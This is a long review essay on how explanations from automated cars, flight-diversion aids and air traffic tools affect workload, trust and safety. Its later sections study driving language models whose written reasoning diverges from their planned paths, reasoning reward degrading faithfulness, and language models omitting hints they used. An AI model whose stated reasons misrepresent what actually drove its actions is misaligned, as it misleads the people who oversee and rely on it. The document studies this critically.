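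Much of the research on transparency and workload used tasks that allow more thought than a takeover on a motorway. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, found that in six of its studies (35%) people responded to proposals from the automation. For example, they chose between plans for uncrewed vehicles, or played an air traffic controller who accepted or rejected advice on keeping aircraft apart. These tasks are more like the captain's diversion than a motorway takeover. The operator has to evaluate a proposal, which includes considering the reasoning behind it, whereas listening to reasons competes with the driver's job of controlling the car.

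Breaking a long explanation into parts may help if events unfold slowly. *Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019) describes an online experiment in which 150 people watched a simulated rover carry out a plan. The researchers left some facts out of the introduction so that parts of the plan would make sense only after an explanation. Some participants received the explanation in parts while the rover worked. The researchers concluded that these participants trusted the rover more, although they also expected the interruptions to increase time pressure. An aid could explain a diversion in the same way, first mentioning the fog and then giving the details of the approach once the captain has turned towards the new airport. This would not work for a car that is about to leave its lane, because there is no time for a second part.

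The need for detail also depends on how uncertain the situation is. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, people diagnosed faults in a spacecraft with advice from an AI. They did worse when the evidence left the diagnosis uncertain, and the fullest explanations were particularly effective at improving their performance in those cases. An operator would therefore benefit more from a long explanation in a confusing emergency, when she has no time to read it, than when she has a simple fault and plenty of time.

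Designers can weigh an explanation's benefits against its drawbacks only by measuring both on the same task. A study of trust alone would miss that an explanation pleased operators but slowed them down. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) compared how different types of explanation affected performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference in a simulator where the situation kept changing.

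### Popular messages and useful ones

In several cases, the explanations people liked were not the ones that helped them. In Koo and colleagues' experiment, the message associated with the fewest road-edge excursions was apparently also the least pleasant. A company that chose its messages by customer survey would have picked "Obstacle ahead", which did not measurably improve steering.

In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, 18 of 30 drivers preferred the robot that volunteered its reasons, a split that could easily be chance. Some of them said that it made them more confident. Drivers with inaccurate information reached a top speed about 5 km/h higher after taking control when the robot volunteered its reasons. This may also be chance, since average and minimum speed did not change, but it is bad to make drivers more confident when their information is wrong.

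Drivers rated the robot that waited for questions as quicker and had a clearer idea of how to deal with it, but they reported more effort (p = 0.05) because they had to work out for themselves what was going on. Many disliked the uncertainty. That dislike could be useful if it made them look at the road, but the study did not track their gaze.

Du and colleagues measured only attitudes, and their participants never had to drive. Their finding is good guidance for making people comfortable in a car that drives itself, but it is not evidence that seven seconds' notice would help a driver take over safely. Comfort matters for its own sake to passengers, whose needs differ from those of a driver who has to supervise the car.

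### Fitting the words to the time

The driving experiments date from 2014 to 2023 and used cars that followed a script, so they are better evidence of how people handle messages than of how a current AI system would write them. Together with the arithmetic, they suggest that what an explanation should say depends on how much time the person has to use it.

| Time left | Content that suits it | Example |
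|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 seconds | Where the hazard is, with no sentence to follow | A tone and an outline around the cyclist |
| 5 to 10 seconds | The instruction, then one short reason | "Take over. Roadworks, left lane." |
| Minutes | The reasons, any doubts, and more detail on request | "Nearest airport closed by fog. Report 20 minutes old." |
| After the event | The cause, and when it might happen again | "The car mistook a metal plate for an obstacle." |

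When the driver has very little time, the evidence is clearer on what to avoid than on what to say. In Koo and colleagues' experiment, drivers steered worst when the car announced only that it was braking, which they could feel for themselves. A picture can show where the hazard is without making the driver wait for a spoken message. The experiment used only spoken messages, so it is unknown whether a picture would have reduced road-edge excursions.

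When a car asks the driver to take over, it should give the instruction before the reason so that he can start to act while he listens to the rest. If it says "Because there are roadworks in the left lane, please take over" at an ordinary pace, he hears nothing he can act on for nearly four seconds. The reason should also tell him where to look. "Sensor confidence is low" may be truthful, but it gives him nothing to look for.

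Because the captain has minutes to spare, she can look up information on request, which drivers could not. She might ignore the age of the fog report while an engine is on fire and open it later, when the cabin crew asks how long the flight will take. But she has to know that the detail exists, so the aid should automatically show any fact that could change her choice and leave only the supporting detail for her to open. For example, it should put a doubtful runway report on the main display but can keep the landing-time calculation in a menu.

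Drivers have the most time to use explanations given after the event, since they can read them in the garage. These explanations also need a different kind of test. The drivers in Körber and colleagues' study felt that they understood the system better, but they may still have been unable to predict the car's next takeover request. Researchers could test this by showing drivers a stretch of road and asking where they expect a takeover request.

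## Do pilots, supervising drivers and passengers need different explanations?

What an explanation should contain depends on what the person can do with it and how long they have to take it in. A passenger in a driverless taxi has plenty of time to hear why the car braked but can do almost nothing with the information, while someone supervising a level 2 car may have to act on it within a second.

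| Recipient | What they can do | What the explanation should help with |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot or air traffic controller | Choose another option | Comparing the options |
| Supervising driver | Brake, steer or take over | Noticing where the car may fail |
| Passenger | Decide whether to ride, perhaps ask the car to stop | Feeling at ease in a car that deserves it |
| Remote supervisor | Advise or direct a car they have not been watching | Catching up with what has happened |

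The same person can change roles during a trip. In a level 3 car, the person behind the wheel is effectively a passenger until the car issues a takeover request, and then has a few seconds to start driving. A message that helped them relax earlier in the trip may make it harder for them to take over.

### Reassuring a passenger and calibrating a driver

Suppose a car is approaching fog. The message "Slowing down for fog" would probably calm a passenger, because it shows that the car has detected the fog. A supervising driver needs a warning that the car may not detect a stationary vehicle in time. That warning would be useless to the passenger and might frighten her.

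The two goals conflict when a message raises trust equally in every situation. In a made-up example, a car meets 100 situations on the road and can't handle five of them. Without messages, a person watches the road anxiously in four of those five and in 40 of the other 95. A friendly voice that explains each manoeuvre halves both numbers. The passenger has 22 fewer anxious moments and is no less safe, since she couldn't have prevented a crash by watching. The driver is also more relaxed, but he now watches in only two of the five situations that the car can't handle.

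Researchers sometimes distinguish *cognitive trust*, a judgement about how well the system performs, from *affective trust*, which comes from how a person feels about it. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) cites earlier work showing that affective trust can be independent of a system's actual reliability, so people may keep trusting or distrusting a car against their own assessment of it. Zhang, Yang and Robert (2021), in *From the Head or the Heart?*, designed an experiment to separate the two because earlier research on cars' explanations had not. *Understanding Explanation Content for Cognitive and Affective Trust in Automated Vehicles* (2025) also makes this distinction and relates it to what the explanation contains.

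A pleasant voice might raise affective trust without telling anyone how well the car drives. That may be enough for a passenger who has already chosen a safe service. It is a hazard for a supervising driver, because the driver's feelings about the car would stay the same in fog, when the car may drive less well.

A passenger's trust still matters because she decides whether to get in. If soothing messages make a badly tested service feel safe, they mislead her about the only decision she controls. Even accurate messages about traffic lights would hardly help her judge the service, and she could learn more from its safety record.

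### What passengers made of the explanations

In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) tested explanations for passengers in real vehicles on the road by adding mixed-reality graphics to the view. Some graphics showed what the car perceived, some showed what it was paying attention to, and some showed both. The graphics appeared either constantly or only in risky situations.

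Showing passengers what the car perceived, without explaining why it behaved as it did, improved their ratings of usability, trust, safety and situation awareness and did not add to their mental burden. In Chen's terms, passengers benefited from level 1 information alone. Kim and colleagues also found that the car could use an estimate of traffic risk to decide when to show an explanation, which would help most when passengers had too much to look at.

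This makes sense if a passenger's main worry is whether the car has seen the cyclist. An outline around the cyclist shows her that it has, so she doesn't need a reason for the braking that follows. A supervising driver could use the same display to look for cyclists without an outline, whom the car may have missed. We can't tell from passengers' approval whether drivers would notice a missing outline.

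Detailed explanations also reveal more of a car's mistakes. In *A transparency paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) studied whether passengers would be happier not hearing about errors that didn't affect the driving, such as mistaking a van for a bus. They gave 39 people three simulated rides in virtual reality, each roughly four to five minutes long, in a level 4 car that described aloud what it saw and why it acted.

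The car drove correctly on all three rides, but its explanations differed. On one ride they were too vague to expose any errors. They used "vehicle" for every moving vehicle, "road users" for pedestrians, and "traffic sign" for a traffic light, without giving its colour. The explanations on the other two rides were specific. One ride had a single error in 22 explanations, in which a car was described as a van. The other had errors in 12 of 24, including one in which a green light was described as switched off.

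| Average rating (1–7) | Vague | Specific, 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Felt like taking control | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |

Passengers felt about equally safe with vague explanations and with specific ones that were nearly always right, although the researchers had predicted that vague explanations would make people feel safer. When half the explanations were wrong, passengers were significantly more anxious than on either of the other rides. They also wanted to take control more than they had with vague explanations, but the difference from the mostly accurate ride was not significant.

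So a company seems to gain little by hiding an occasional harmless error from passengers. But every ride included explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether any of them reassured people more than silence would have. The versions also used different routes, and the vague ride lasted 330 seconds, compared with 256 and 274 for the others.

As with Kaufman and colleagues' faulty explanations, such anxiety would be a mistake in a real car only if the explanations and the driving relied on different readings of the scene. If they rely on the same reading, a vague message that calms a passenger hides evidence of a real fault. Omeiza and colleagues cite research in which placebo explanations had positive effects similar to real ones. Companies therefore have a reason to prefer whatever keeps passengers calm, so someone other than the passenger has to see the errors. The researchers favour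 matching the level of detail to people's roles, and point out that logs of detailed explanations could help developers improve the car's perception.

They also looked for signs of anxiety in passengers' eye movements, which might let a car reassure only those who need it. They found no significant link between anxiety and eye movements. However, they used one researcher's gaze as the standard for normal, and that researcher took the same rides already knowing what would happen, so a better standard might give a different result.

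For passengers too, understanding a car better does not necessarily mean trusting it more. *Why Not Explain?*, an earlier study of 101 people by Omeiza, Kollnig and colleagues, found that causal explanations helped people understand and assess driving events better, but did not directly increase their trust. Körber and colleagues found much the same with drivers.

### Experts and novices with the same partner

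Pilots and controllers can act on a reason, but they already know so much that an explanation may tell them nothing new. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) studied this in the building game Minecraft. A person and a software partner had to complete a four-level, 89-piece house as fast as possible. The partner could gather materials and make parts, but only the person could build.

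In a first experiment, 48 people each watched three episodes of play in random order and answered questions whenever the screen went blank. One episode had no explanation, one had a short status line about what the AI partner was doing, and one showed the partner's whole decision rule as a small branching diagram with the active branch highlighted. Both explanations helped people understand the partner's decisions, and the diagram also helped them predict its next action. Neither improved their perception of the scene, which they could already see.

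Thirty others then played the game themselves. All had at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft, and each built the house alone before building it three times with the partner. The researchers divided them by solo building time into 17 "experts" and 13 "novices".

Novices finished faster with the status line than with no explanation. The diagram did not make them faster, although it had produced the best predictions in the first experiment. Experts were slower with explanations than without them. They were also slower when the display included the partner's guess about what the expert was doing than when it showed only how the partner chose its own actions.

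Paleja and colleagues think experts gained little from attending to the display because the partner already behaved as a good player would expect. A status line that takes two seconds to read is worth reading if it saves a novice five seconds of confusion, but not if it saves an expert only one. Both novices and experts still rated the partner with the diagram as more intelligent than the one with no explanation.

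The result for experts is fragile. The researchers made the split after seeing that building times fell into two clusters, and the statistic for the experts' slowdown corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04. The experts were aged 18 to 23, and their expertise was in building quickly in a game. Their partner was reliable and cooperative, so nobody needed the display to catch a mistake. An airline captain may be an expert on diversions but a novice with the aid, particularly if it weighs airports in a way that pilots would not.

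### A heat map for air traffic controllers

For a later experiment, reported in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) recruited 21 people at France's national civil aviation school in Toulouse. Eleven were experts, mostly instructors, with an average of 15 years' operational experience, and ten were students about to join a control centre.

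An algorithm proposed flight paths to keep aircraft apart. It generated many sets of paths and scored them for conflicts, length and number of turns. It then repeatedly altered and recombined the sets, mostly building on the best, before choosing one. The plain version showed controllers the proposed paths, the instructions to give each aircraft, and how close the aircraft would come to each other. The other version added a heat map of the paths the algorithm had explored. Green areas showed where an aircraft could fly while staying more than seven nautical miles from the others, and red areas showed where it could not.

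This is more than a justification of the algorithm's choice. A controller who would rather turn an aircraft left than right can see whether a left turn is safe, which brings the map close to Miller's evaluative AI. (It also differs from the heat maps that try to show which inputs influenced a neural network, which may not reflect how the network works.)

The researchers estimated mental workload from electrical activity in the brain, recorded with a headset. Here are their main results:

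| Measure | Effect of adding the heat map | Did the effect differ between experts and students? |
|---|---|---|
| Workload, from brain activity | Lower (p = 0.034) | No significant difference |
| Willingness to use the tool | Higher (p = 0.048) | No significant difference |
| Acceptance, from brain activity | Not significant (p = 0.070) | No significant difference |
| Expected effect on own work | Not significant (p = 0.62) | No significant difference |

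Students were more willing than experts to use either version and expected it to affect their work more. In the interviews, students generally preferred the map, while experts favoured the plain version. Experts worried that the map would clutter the display and hide critical information, and that relying on AI solutions would take up their time and reduce their control.

The questionnaire and interview results may both be right. With 21 people, the statistical tests could easily have missed a difference between the groups, so the results don't show that the map helped experts as much as students. The experts were also 19 years older on average, so their preferences may reflect age as well as skill. Neither of the two significant effects would remain significant after a standard correction for testing four measures.

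Lower workload could also be a bad sign. A controller might work less hard because the map made the solution easier to check, or because its colours made checking seem unnecessary. The results do not show how often controllers accepted a poor solution. Some participants, especially students, began to doubt their own solutions when the algorithm proposed a different one. That doubt could help a student who was wrong, but it could also lead a student who was right to follow the algorithm.

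Experts told the researchers that they needed more explainability before they could trust a system, but they did not want all of it on the radar screen during live traffic. Participants thought the map was more useful for training and planning, and both groups liked the idea of calling up the tools on demand. Cartocci and colleagues also cite earlier research that found controllers value explanations most when they disagree with the AI's advice or must document a decision. An explanation often just gives them more to read when the advice matches what they had in mind.

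Controllers need different explanations depending on where they work. The researchers recommend very short explanations for tower controllers, who may have to intervene immediately. Controllers who manage aircraft between airports have more time to explore a map, and most of the experts in this experiment came from this group.

### How much detail pilots wanted

*User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios* (Ternus, 2024), a study at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), tested an aid that warns airline pilots about conditions ahead during normal flight. The aid shows messages on a timeline of the route and rates nearby airports. Eighteen professional pilots with Airbus licences each flew two scenarios in a simulator based on the A320 family. In one, from Dublin to Munich, the crosswind at Munich rose above the airline's limit. In the other, from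 Madrid to Munich, snow threatened to close both runways.

Nine pilots had a version with two extra pages. One page gave more information about each message, including the source of the data and the system's confidence. The second listed the conditions behind each airport's rating. The other nine pilots had the messages and ratings without these pages.

The extra detail made no significant difference to trust on any of the established questionnaires. When asked directly how much they trusted the system, both groups averaged 3.67 out of 5 after the first flight and 3.78 after the second. The groups did differ on whether they had enough information to trust it *adequately*. After the second flight, pilots with the extra pages averaged 3.78 on this question, and those without averaged 2.67.

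Ternus reports that difference as statistically significant, but by standard tables for groups of nine, it falls just short of significance unless the test counts only an improvement. It also came from one of many questions. Some pilots with the extra pages forgot during the first flight that they could open them, which may be why the difference appeared only after the second flight.

If the difference is real, it is what a designer should hope for when explaining an aid's advice to professionals. The pilots trusted the aid no more than their colleagues did, but felt they had better grounds for their trust. Pilots can still feel well informed and trust an aid too much or too little. Ternus wrote the messages by hand with help from experts, and the study measured opinions, so it can't show whether the extra pages would have helped anyone spot a bad recommendation.

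The pilots' requests are more informative than their ratings. Most of the pilots without the extra pages clicked on the airport's status to look for more detail, although nobody had told them they could. Seven of the nine pilots in each group wanted more explanatory detail than they had. Pilots valued knowing the source of the data, wanted to open the original report, and asked for the time of each update, as one of the pilots interviewed in Munich had. They were less sure about the confidence level, which several said they could assess only after using the system for a while. One pilot suggested that seeing how the aid weighted each factor would help him check whether it had overlooked something important. Seeing those weights could have revealed that the medical emergency was missing from NASA's planner.

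All of these requests are for information that pilots can check. A taxi passenger would not need details such as the time of a runway report. The pilots also wanted most of the detail kept off the main screen, and two complained about how much text the messages already contained. Like the controllers, they seemed to want a lot of explanation available but very little of it displayed at once.

### Joining from a distance

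Remote supervisors need more background than anyone inside the vehicle. Suppose a driverless taxi has stopped behind a delivery van and requests help. The passenger has watched it happen, so "Waiting for the vehicle ahead" is enough for her. The supervisor was dealing with another car a moment ago, so he needs to know how long the taxi has been there, whether the van is parked or queuing, what the taxi has already tried, and why it can't drive around the van.

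If he takes 20 seconds to work this out, a car travelling at 50 km/h will cover about 278 metres. He would be too late to prevent an imminent crash, but he could still help a car that is able to stop and wait. A short history of the last minute would probably help him more than a reason for the latest manoeuvre.

He also needs to see the errors that a company might prefer to hide from passengers. Omeiza and colleagues suggest that telling operators about a car's imperfect perception could help them recognize when to take control remotely. If the taxi has mistaken the parked van for a queue of traffic, the supervisor can't tell from the word "vehicle" what he has to correct. A confident wrong diagnosis could be worse, because he has no memory of the scene to check it against and may look only at the camera view that seems to confirm it.

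None of the passenger or driver experiments tested how explanations affect remote staff who handle dozens of stopped cars in a shift. The nearest comparison is NASA's 2016 simulation, in which pilots on the ground diverted one aircraft after another without having flown any of them. They checked the weather less often once the display gave them a probability of landing. Staff handling stopped cars might also check less if they were given a plausible explanation for each stop.

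A taxi company's description of its control room could show what remote staff can see, but not whether they use that information well. Researchers could test this by asking trained supervisors to handle a series of stopped cars remotely. Some supervisors would get a history and a diagnosis of each stop, while others would get only the camera views. Some of the diagnoses would be deliberately wrong.

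## Does the explanation describe what the system actually did?

An explanation can mislead a remote supervisor even when it matches what is on the street. Suppose a stopped taxi reports "Waiting for the delivery van", and the camera shows a delivery van. If the taxi actually stopped because its software misclassified a shadow as a kerb, it will still be there after the van drives off. Participants in Kaufman and colleagues' study lost confidence in a car when its explanations contradicted the scene, but the supervisor here would see no contradiction.

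A *faithful explanation* gives the factors that actually produced the system's output, while a plausible one only has to make sense to the reader. How faithful an explanation is likely to be depends largely on how the software produces it.

### Four ways to produce an explanation

A rule-based planner can report its own calculations. For example, a hypothetical, simplified version of NASA's landing planner could give each airport risk points for crosswind, visibility and runway, then rank the airports by total. For a rejected airport, it would put the factor with the most points into a ready-made sentence such as "Crosswind too high". Those points also count toward the ranking, so the sentence cannot name a factor that the planner ignored.

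An explanation that names the largest item in a score can still give the wrong impression. Suppose fewer points are better, and the rejected airport has 20 points (8 for crosswind, 7 for visibility and 5 for the runway) while the chosen airport has 10. Crosswind is the largest item, but without it the rejected airport would still have 12 points and lose.

A neural network has no such list of items. It turns a camera image into a braking or steering command through millions of multiplications. To explain the command, engineers run a separate calculation afterwards that estimates how much each part of the image mattered. For example, they cover one patch of the image at a time and record how much the output changes. The result is a heat map, with the most influential areas in the brightest colours. Engineers use the same network to make the map, but the network doesn't use the map to produce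 the command. A bright patch at a crossing doesn't show whether the network responded to the pedestrian or to the white stripes under her feet.

Other systems put a separate language model beside the driving software. The British company Wayve launched one called LINGO-1 in September 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that it could answer customers' questions and explain the reasoning behind the car's driving. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve had trained it on commentary that human drivers gave as they drove. But LINGO-1 was an open-loop commentator, so its output did not control the car. In such a design, the driving software plans a path from camera images and the language model generates words from the same images, but little else connects the words to the path. If the language model detects a cyclist whom the driving software has missed, the passenger may hear that the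 car is giving way to the cyclist while it drives straight on.

Wayve's next model, LINGO-2, produced both the path and the commentary. Automotive World's *Driving with Language* calls it the first model of its kind on public roads. According to IoT World Today's *Language Model Enhances Road Navigation, Provides Commentary*, camera images and information about the road's speed rules go into a single language model. Using one model for both outputs should make contradictions between the path and the commentary less likely, but it doesn't rule them out. *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a project by researchers at Wayve and in Tübingen, warns that a model's answers may not match its behaviour unless they are grounded in its actions. The SimLingo model also has a "dreaming mode", in which it predicts a path to match an instruction such as "Drive towards the cone." This ties words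 to actions, but a model that can follow instructions may still give the wrong reasons for its driving.

The closest connection comes from writing the reasoning before choosing the path. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (Nvidia, 2025) describes a model that works in this order:

1. It converts camera images and the car's recent motion into a form that a language model can process.
2. The language model writes a short account of what the car should do and why, such as nudging right to avoid construction barriers.
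3. A second component, the *action expert*, starts from random numbers and refines them in a few steps into a path for about the next six seconds.

The whole process takes 99 milliseconds, including 70 to write roughly 40 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning. The action expert, which chooses the car's path, has access to this reasoning and can be influenced by it. However, *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the action expert also draws directly on the language model's stored representation of the images, the car's motion and the prompt. It can therefore choose a path without using the written reasoning.

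### Would the car have slowed anyway?

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian crossing with a speed bump just in front of it. A pedestrian steps out, the car slows to 20 km/h, and the display reads "Slowing for pedestrian". Engineers can test the explanation by editing the pedestrian or the bump out of the camera images and running the software again. These are invented results:

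| What the images show | Speed at the crossing |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian and speed bump | 20 km/h |
| Speed bump only | 20 km/h |
| Pedestrian only | 45 km/h |
| Neither | 50 km/h |

The explanation is unfaithful because the car would have slowed to 20 km/h even without the pedestrian. A driver who believed it would expect the car to slow for a pedestrian at the next crossing, but if that crossing has no bump, the car will go through at 45 km/h.

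Removing only the pedestrian would not have been a sufficient test. Suppose either the pedestrian or the bump alone were enough to slow the car to 20 km/h. Removing the pedestrian from the original scene would then change nothing. "Slowing for pedestrian" would be incomplete, but the driver could rely on it. Engineers have to remove the other possible causes as well before they call a reason false.

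If the software writes its reason before it chooses a path, engineers can also edit the words while keeping the images the same. They might replace "Slowing for pedestrian" with "Crossing clear, keep speed" and see whether the car still slows. If it does, the words did not control its speed.

That alone would not make the words false. A sentence on a planner's display can correctly report a number that the planner used to rank the airports, even though editing the sentence would not change the ranking. Editing the words tests whether the reasoning is a step in the decision, while editing the scene tests whether the stated cause made a difference. A model can pass either test and fail the other.

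### Early tests

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that some heat maps depended little on the network they were supposed to explain. For *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, they replaced a trained network's learned values with random ones, so that it could no longer recognize anything. A faithful map should then have changed drastically. Maps from some methods did, but others looked almost the same because they mostly traced the edges in the picture. An engineer who judged those maps by eye could easily have approved them, since edges tend to coincide with the objects a person would look at.

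In the same year, Jinkyu Kim and colleagues published *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, which describes one of the first systems to explain driving in sentences. They trained the language component to concentrate on the parts of the image that the driving network weighted most heavily. This connected the sentences to those parts of the image, but not to how the network used them. The model learned from explanations written by people who had watched videos of other people driving and could only infer why a driver had braked, for example.

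Nvidia's training text has the same limitation on a much larger scale. *Alpamayo-R1* reports 700,000 video segments with written reasons. Human annotators or AI models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 looked for possible causes in the two seconds before a key moment, used the next six seconds to identify what the driver decided, and wrote a reason that linked the causes to the decision. Taking causes only from the earlier footage kept them from citing events that the driver could not yet have seen. But the reasons are still observers' accounts of human drivers' decisions, and learning to imitate them does not teach a model to report its own calculations.

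### Models that reason before they drive

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) tested how much driving models depend on their reasoning by training versions without it. The training used about 50,000 examples from recorded drives, each with camera images and a text giving the car's speed, recent positions and route. The table shows driving scores out of 100 over three seconds. In the "simulated driving" column, the car had to follow its own plans.

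| Version of the model | Comparison with recorded drives | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Images, text and reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| No reasoning | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| No reasoning and no images | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Images and reasoning, but no text about speed, positions or route | 54.6 | 79.2 |
| Full version, with its decision swapped for an incompatible one | 92.4 | 92.2 |

The model drove just as well by this measure with neither reasoning nor images. Song and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning was a by-product and that the model mostly extrapolated from the car's own motion. When they reversed the sideways part of the car's recent movement in the text, the reasoning in every output they inspected still correctly supported, for example, a left turn, while the planned path went right.

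These results partly reflect a weakness in the test. In most traffic, a car's recent movement predicts its next three seconds well, so a model could score well without learning to use anything else. The researchers had also trained these models themselves, and a company's model might depend more on its reasoning. Nvidia's model seemed to benefit somewhat from its reasoning. In difficult recorded scenes, a small version that wrote reasons predicted paths 12% closer to the real ones than a version that produced only paths. In 75 simulated scenes, a model that wrote reasons left the road 11% of the time, compared with 17% for one that did not.

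Better driving after training on reasons doesn't make any particular reason faithful. Nvidia therefore measured whether the reasoning and the path agreed. Software classified the path as a series of simple actions, such as slowing down or steering left, and compared them with the behaviour described in the text. A match counted only if both the speed and the steering agreed. Nvidia then gave a small version of the model further training with different rewards:

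| Training | Quality of reasoning (0–5) | Agreement between reasoning and path (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of examples only | 3.1 | 0.62 |
| With a reward for good reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 |
| With rewards for good reasoning and for agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 |

Rewarding the model for good reasoning improved the reasoning but made it match the car's path less closely. Another AI model graded the reasoning by comparing it with a reference answer, so the reasoning could score well regardless of what the car then did. This is a reason to doubt that fluent explanations are a sign of competence.

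The 0.85 is encouraging, but it measures only whether the text describes what the car will do, not whether it gives the real reason. "Stopping for the pedestrian" would count as agreement even if the car stopped for a red light. Nvidia had also rewarded the model for passing this kind of check, so independent tests are better evidence.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues at the South Korean institute KAIST have since carried out such tests. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), they edited the reasoning of four driving models and measured how far the planned path moved. Because a model may react to any change of wording, they subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase. For comparison, they also blanked out the cameras.

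| Model | Decision rewritten | Reasoning deleted | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | −0.02 m | 0.18 m | 2.41 m |
| AutoVLA | 0.26 m | 0.67 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 m | 0.22 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.64 m | under 0.01 m | 3.28 m |

These are average distances along the path, and ORION's figures come from a different set of scenes. Rewriting the decision had no measurable effect on ORION. Removing AutoVLA's reasoning had a larger effect on it than rewriting the decision, so the presence of some text seems to have mattered more than its content.

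Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to the content of its reasoning, but changing its stated decision moved the end of the path only 2.1 metres more, on average, than paraphrasing it did. A car travelling at 36 km/h covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds if it keeps its speed, and about 25 metres if it brakes gently to a stop. Some of the changes concerned small sideways movements, for which two metres is a lot, but the average is still hard to explain if the model does what its text says. Deleting the reasoning had almost no effect, perhaps because the images usually supply the same information.

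Manalu and colleagues also checked whether cars that announced a move to the left or right ended up on that side. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 cases on one set of scenes and 66 of 74 on another. Alpamayo-1.5 did so in only 71 of 155 cases and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, both close to chance. Nvidia promotes Alpamayo as explaining its spatial decisions to developers, and gives the example of a nudge to the left to leave more room for construction cones.

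The test may be unfair to small movements like that one. A car that moves left around some cones and then returns to its lane may end up no further left than it started, and on a right-hand bend it will end up further right. AutoVLA's left and right paths typically ended about seven metres apart, which suggests many of them were turns at junctions, where the direction is obvious. A fairer test would compare the path with the lane at the moment of the nudge.

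The results for AutoVLA show that a system's text can match its action without having much influence on it. The text usually gave the right direction, but rewriting it changed the path only slightly. The text and the path may both have come from the same driving instruction, in which case the text would predict the car's movement well but poorly explain why the car moved that way.

To test the reasons themselves, Manalu and colleagues used image-editing software to remove 425 objects that three models had named in their explanations, along with the objects' shadows and reflections. None of the new explanations treated the removed object as still present, so the text did respond to the images. However, the planned path did not always follow the new text. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's explanation first gave a stopped truck as the reason to nudge right. With the truck removed, the new explanation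 described a nudge to the left for a different vehicle, but the planned path stayed about the same. The researchers don't report how often such contradictions occurred.

Language models that only answer questions have a similar weakness. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints into questions and found that models often used a hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Manalu and colleagues cite more recent researchers who caution that omitting one influence does not make the rest of the reasoning unfaithful, and that no single test can establish whether reasoning is faithful. If a diversion aid is built on such a model, its paragraph about fog and runway length may be accurate and still omit the factor that decided its choice.

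### Is a simplified reason good enough?

Operators don't need every detail, and EASA's criteria call for an explanation at a suitable level of abstraction. On this view, a simplified account is good enough if it lets the operator predict what the system will do. People already use equipment they understand only roughly.

Afroogh and colleagues argue against accepting such accounts of opaque models. An explanation that matched everything the model computes would be the model itself, and the model would not be opaque. Any simpler account produced afterwards must therefore differ from the model, and users often cannot tell where. Some critics go further and argue that a plausible but false reason is worse than none, because it stops people from looking for the real one.

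Every explanation does lose something, but leaving out a detail is different from giving a false cause. Suppose the driver in the earlier example passes 100 crossings with pedestrians on them, and 90 have speed bumps. If he believes that the car slows for pedestrians, he will predict correctly 90% of the time. He has to brake himself at the other ten crossings, but he will be relaxed at all of them. With no explanation, he would probably have watched the car more closely. If he knew instead that the car slows for bumps but often not for pedestrians, his account would also be crude, but he would be ready to brake at the right crossings.

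A simplified explanation can help a supervising driver predict the car's behaviour correctly most of the time and still be unsafe, if its errors fall mainly in the situations where the driver would have to step in. Designers could check for this by asking drivers to predict what the car will do at crossings with and without bumps. Engineers who believed the false reason might also look for faults in the wrong place.

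### Rules that a pilot could read

Another response is to avoid opaque models where a readable one works just as well. *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions* (Quintero Guzman, Suchan and Djartov, 2026) compares opaque and readable models for choosing a diversion airport. The work is part of the same German Aerospace Center project as the aid that Ternus tested.

One study used a *learning classifier system* to choose between airports. This kind of software builds up IF–THEN rules and keeps adjusting them according to how well each one predicts. Each case offered three airports, described by seven factors such as crosswind, remaining fuel and spare runway length. When a new case arrives, the software finds all the rules whose conditions fit and uses the most successful ones to choose an airport. The explanation is faithful because it shows the rules the software used to make that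 choice.

The researchers tried two kinds of rule and compared them with a small neural network:

| Model | How readable it is | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Rules with a separate range for each factor | High | 78.3% |
| Neural network | Low | 82.2% |
| Rules that combine factors | Moderate | 86.3% |

A rule that sets a separate range for each factor might read "IF the crosswind is below 15 knots AND the spare runway is over 600 metres, THEN choose this airport". A pilot could check each condition in turn. Other rules combine factors, so a longer runway might compensate for a stronger crosswind. Each combined rule covers a tilted oval region in 21 dimensions, seven for each airport. The researchers concede that these rules are difficult to interpret.

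The study therefore gives only qualified support to the idea that readable models can be as accurate as others. The rules that were more accurate than the neural network were not easy for a pilot to read, and the readable rules were the least accurate of the three.

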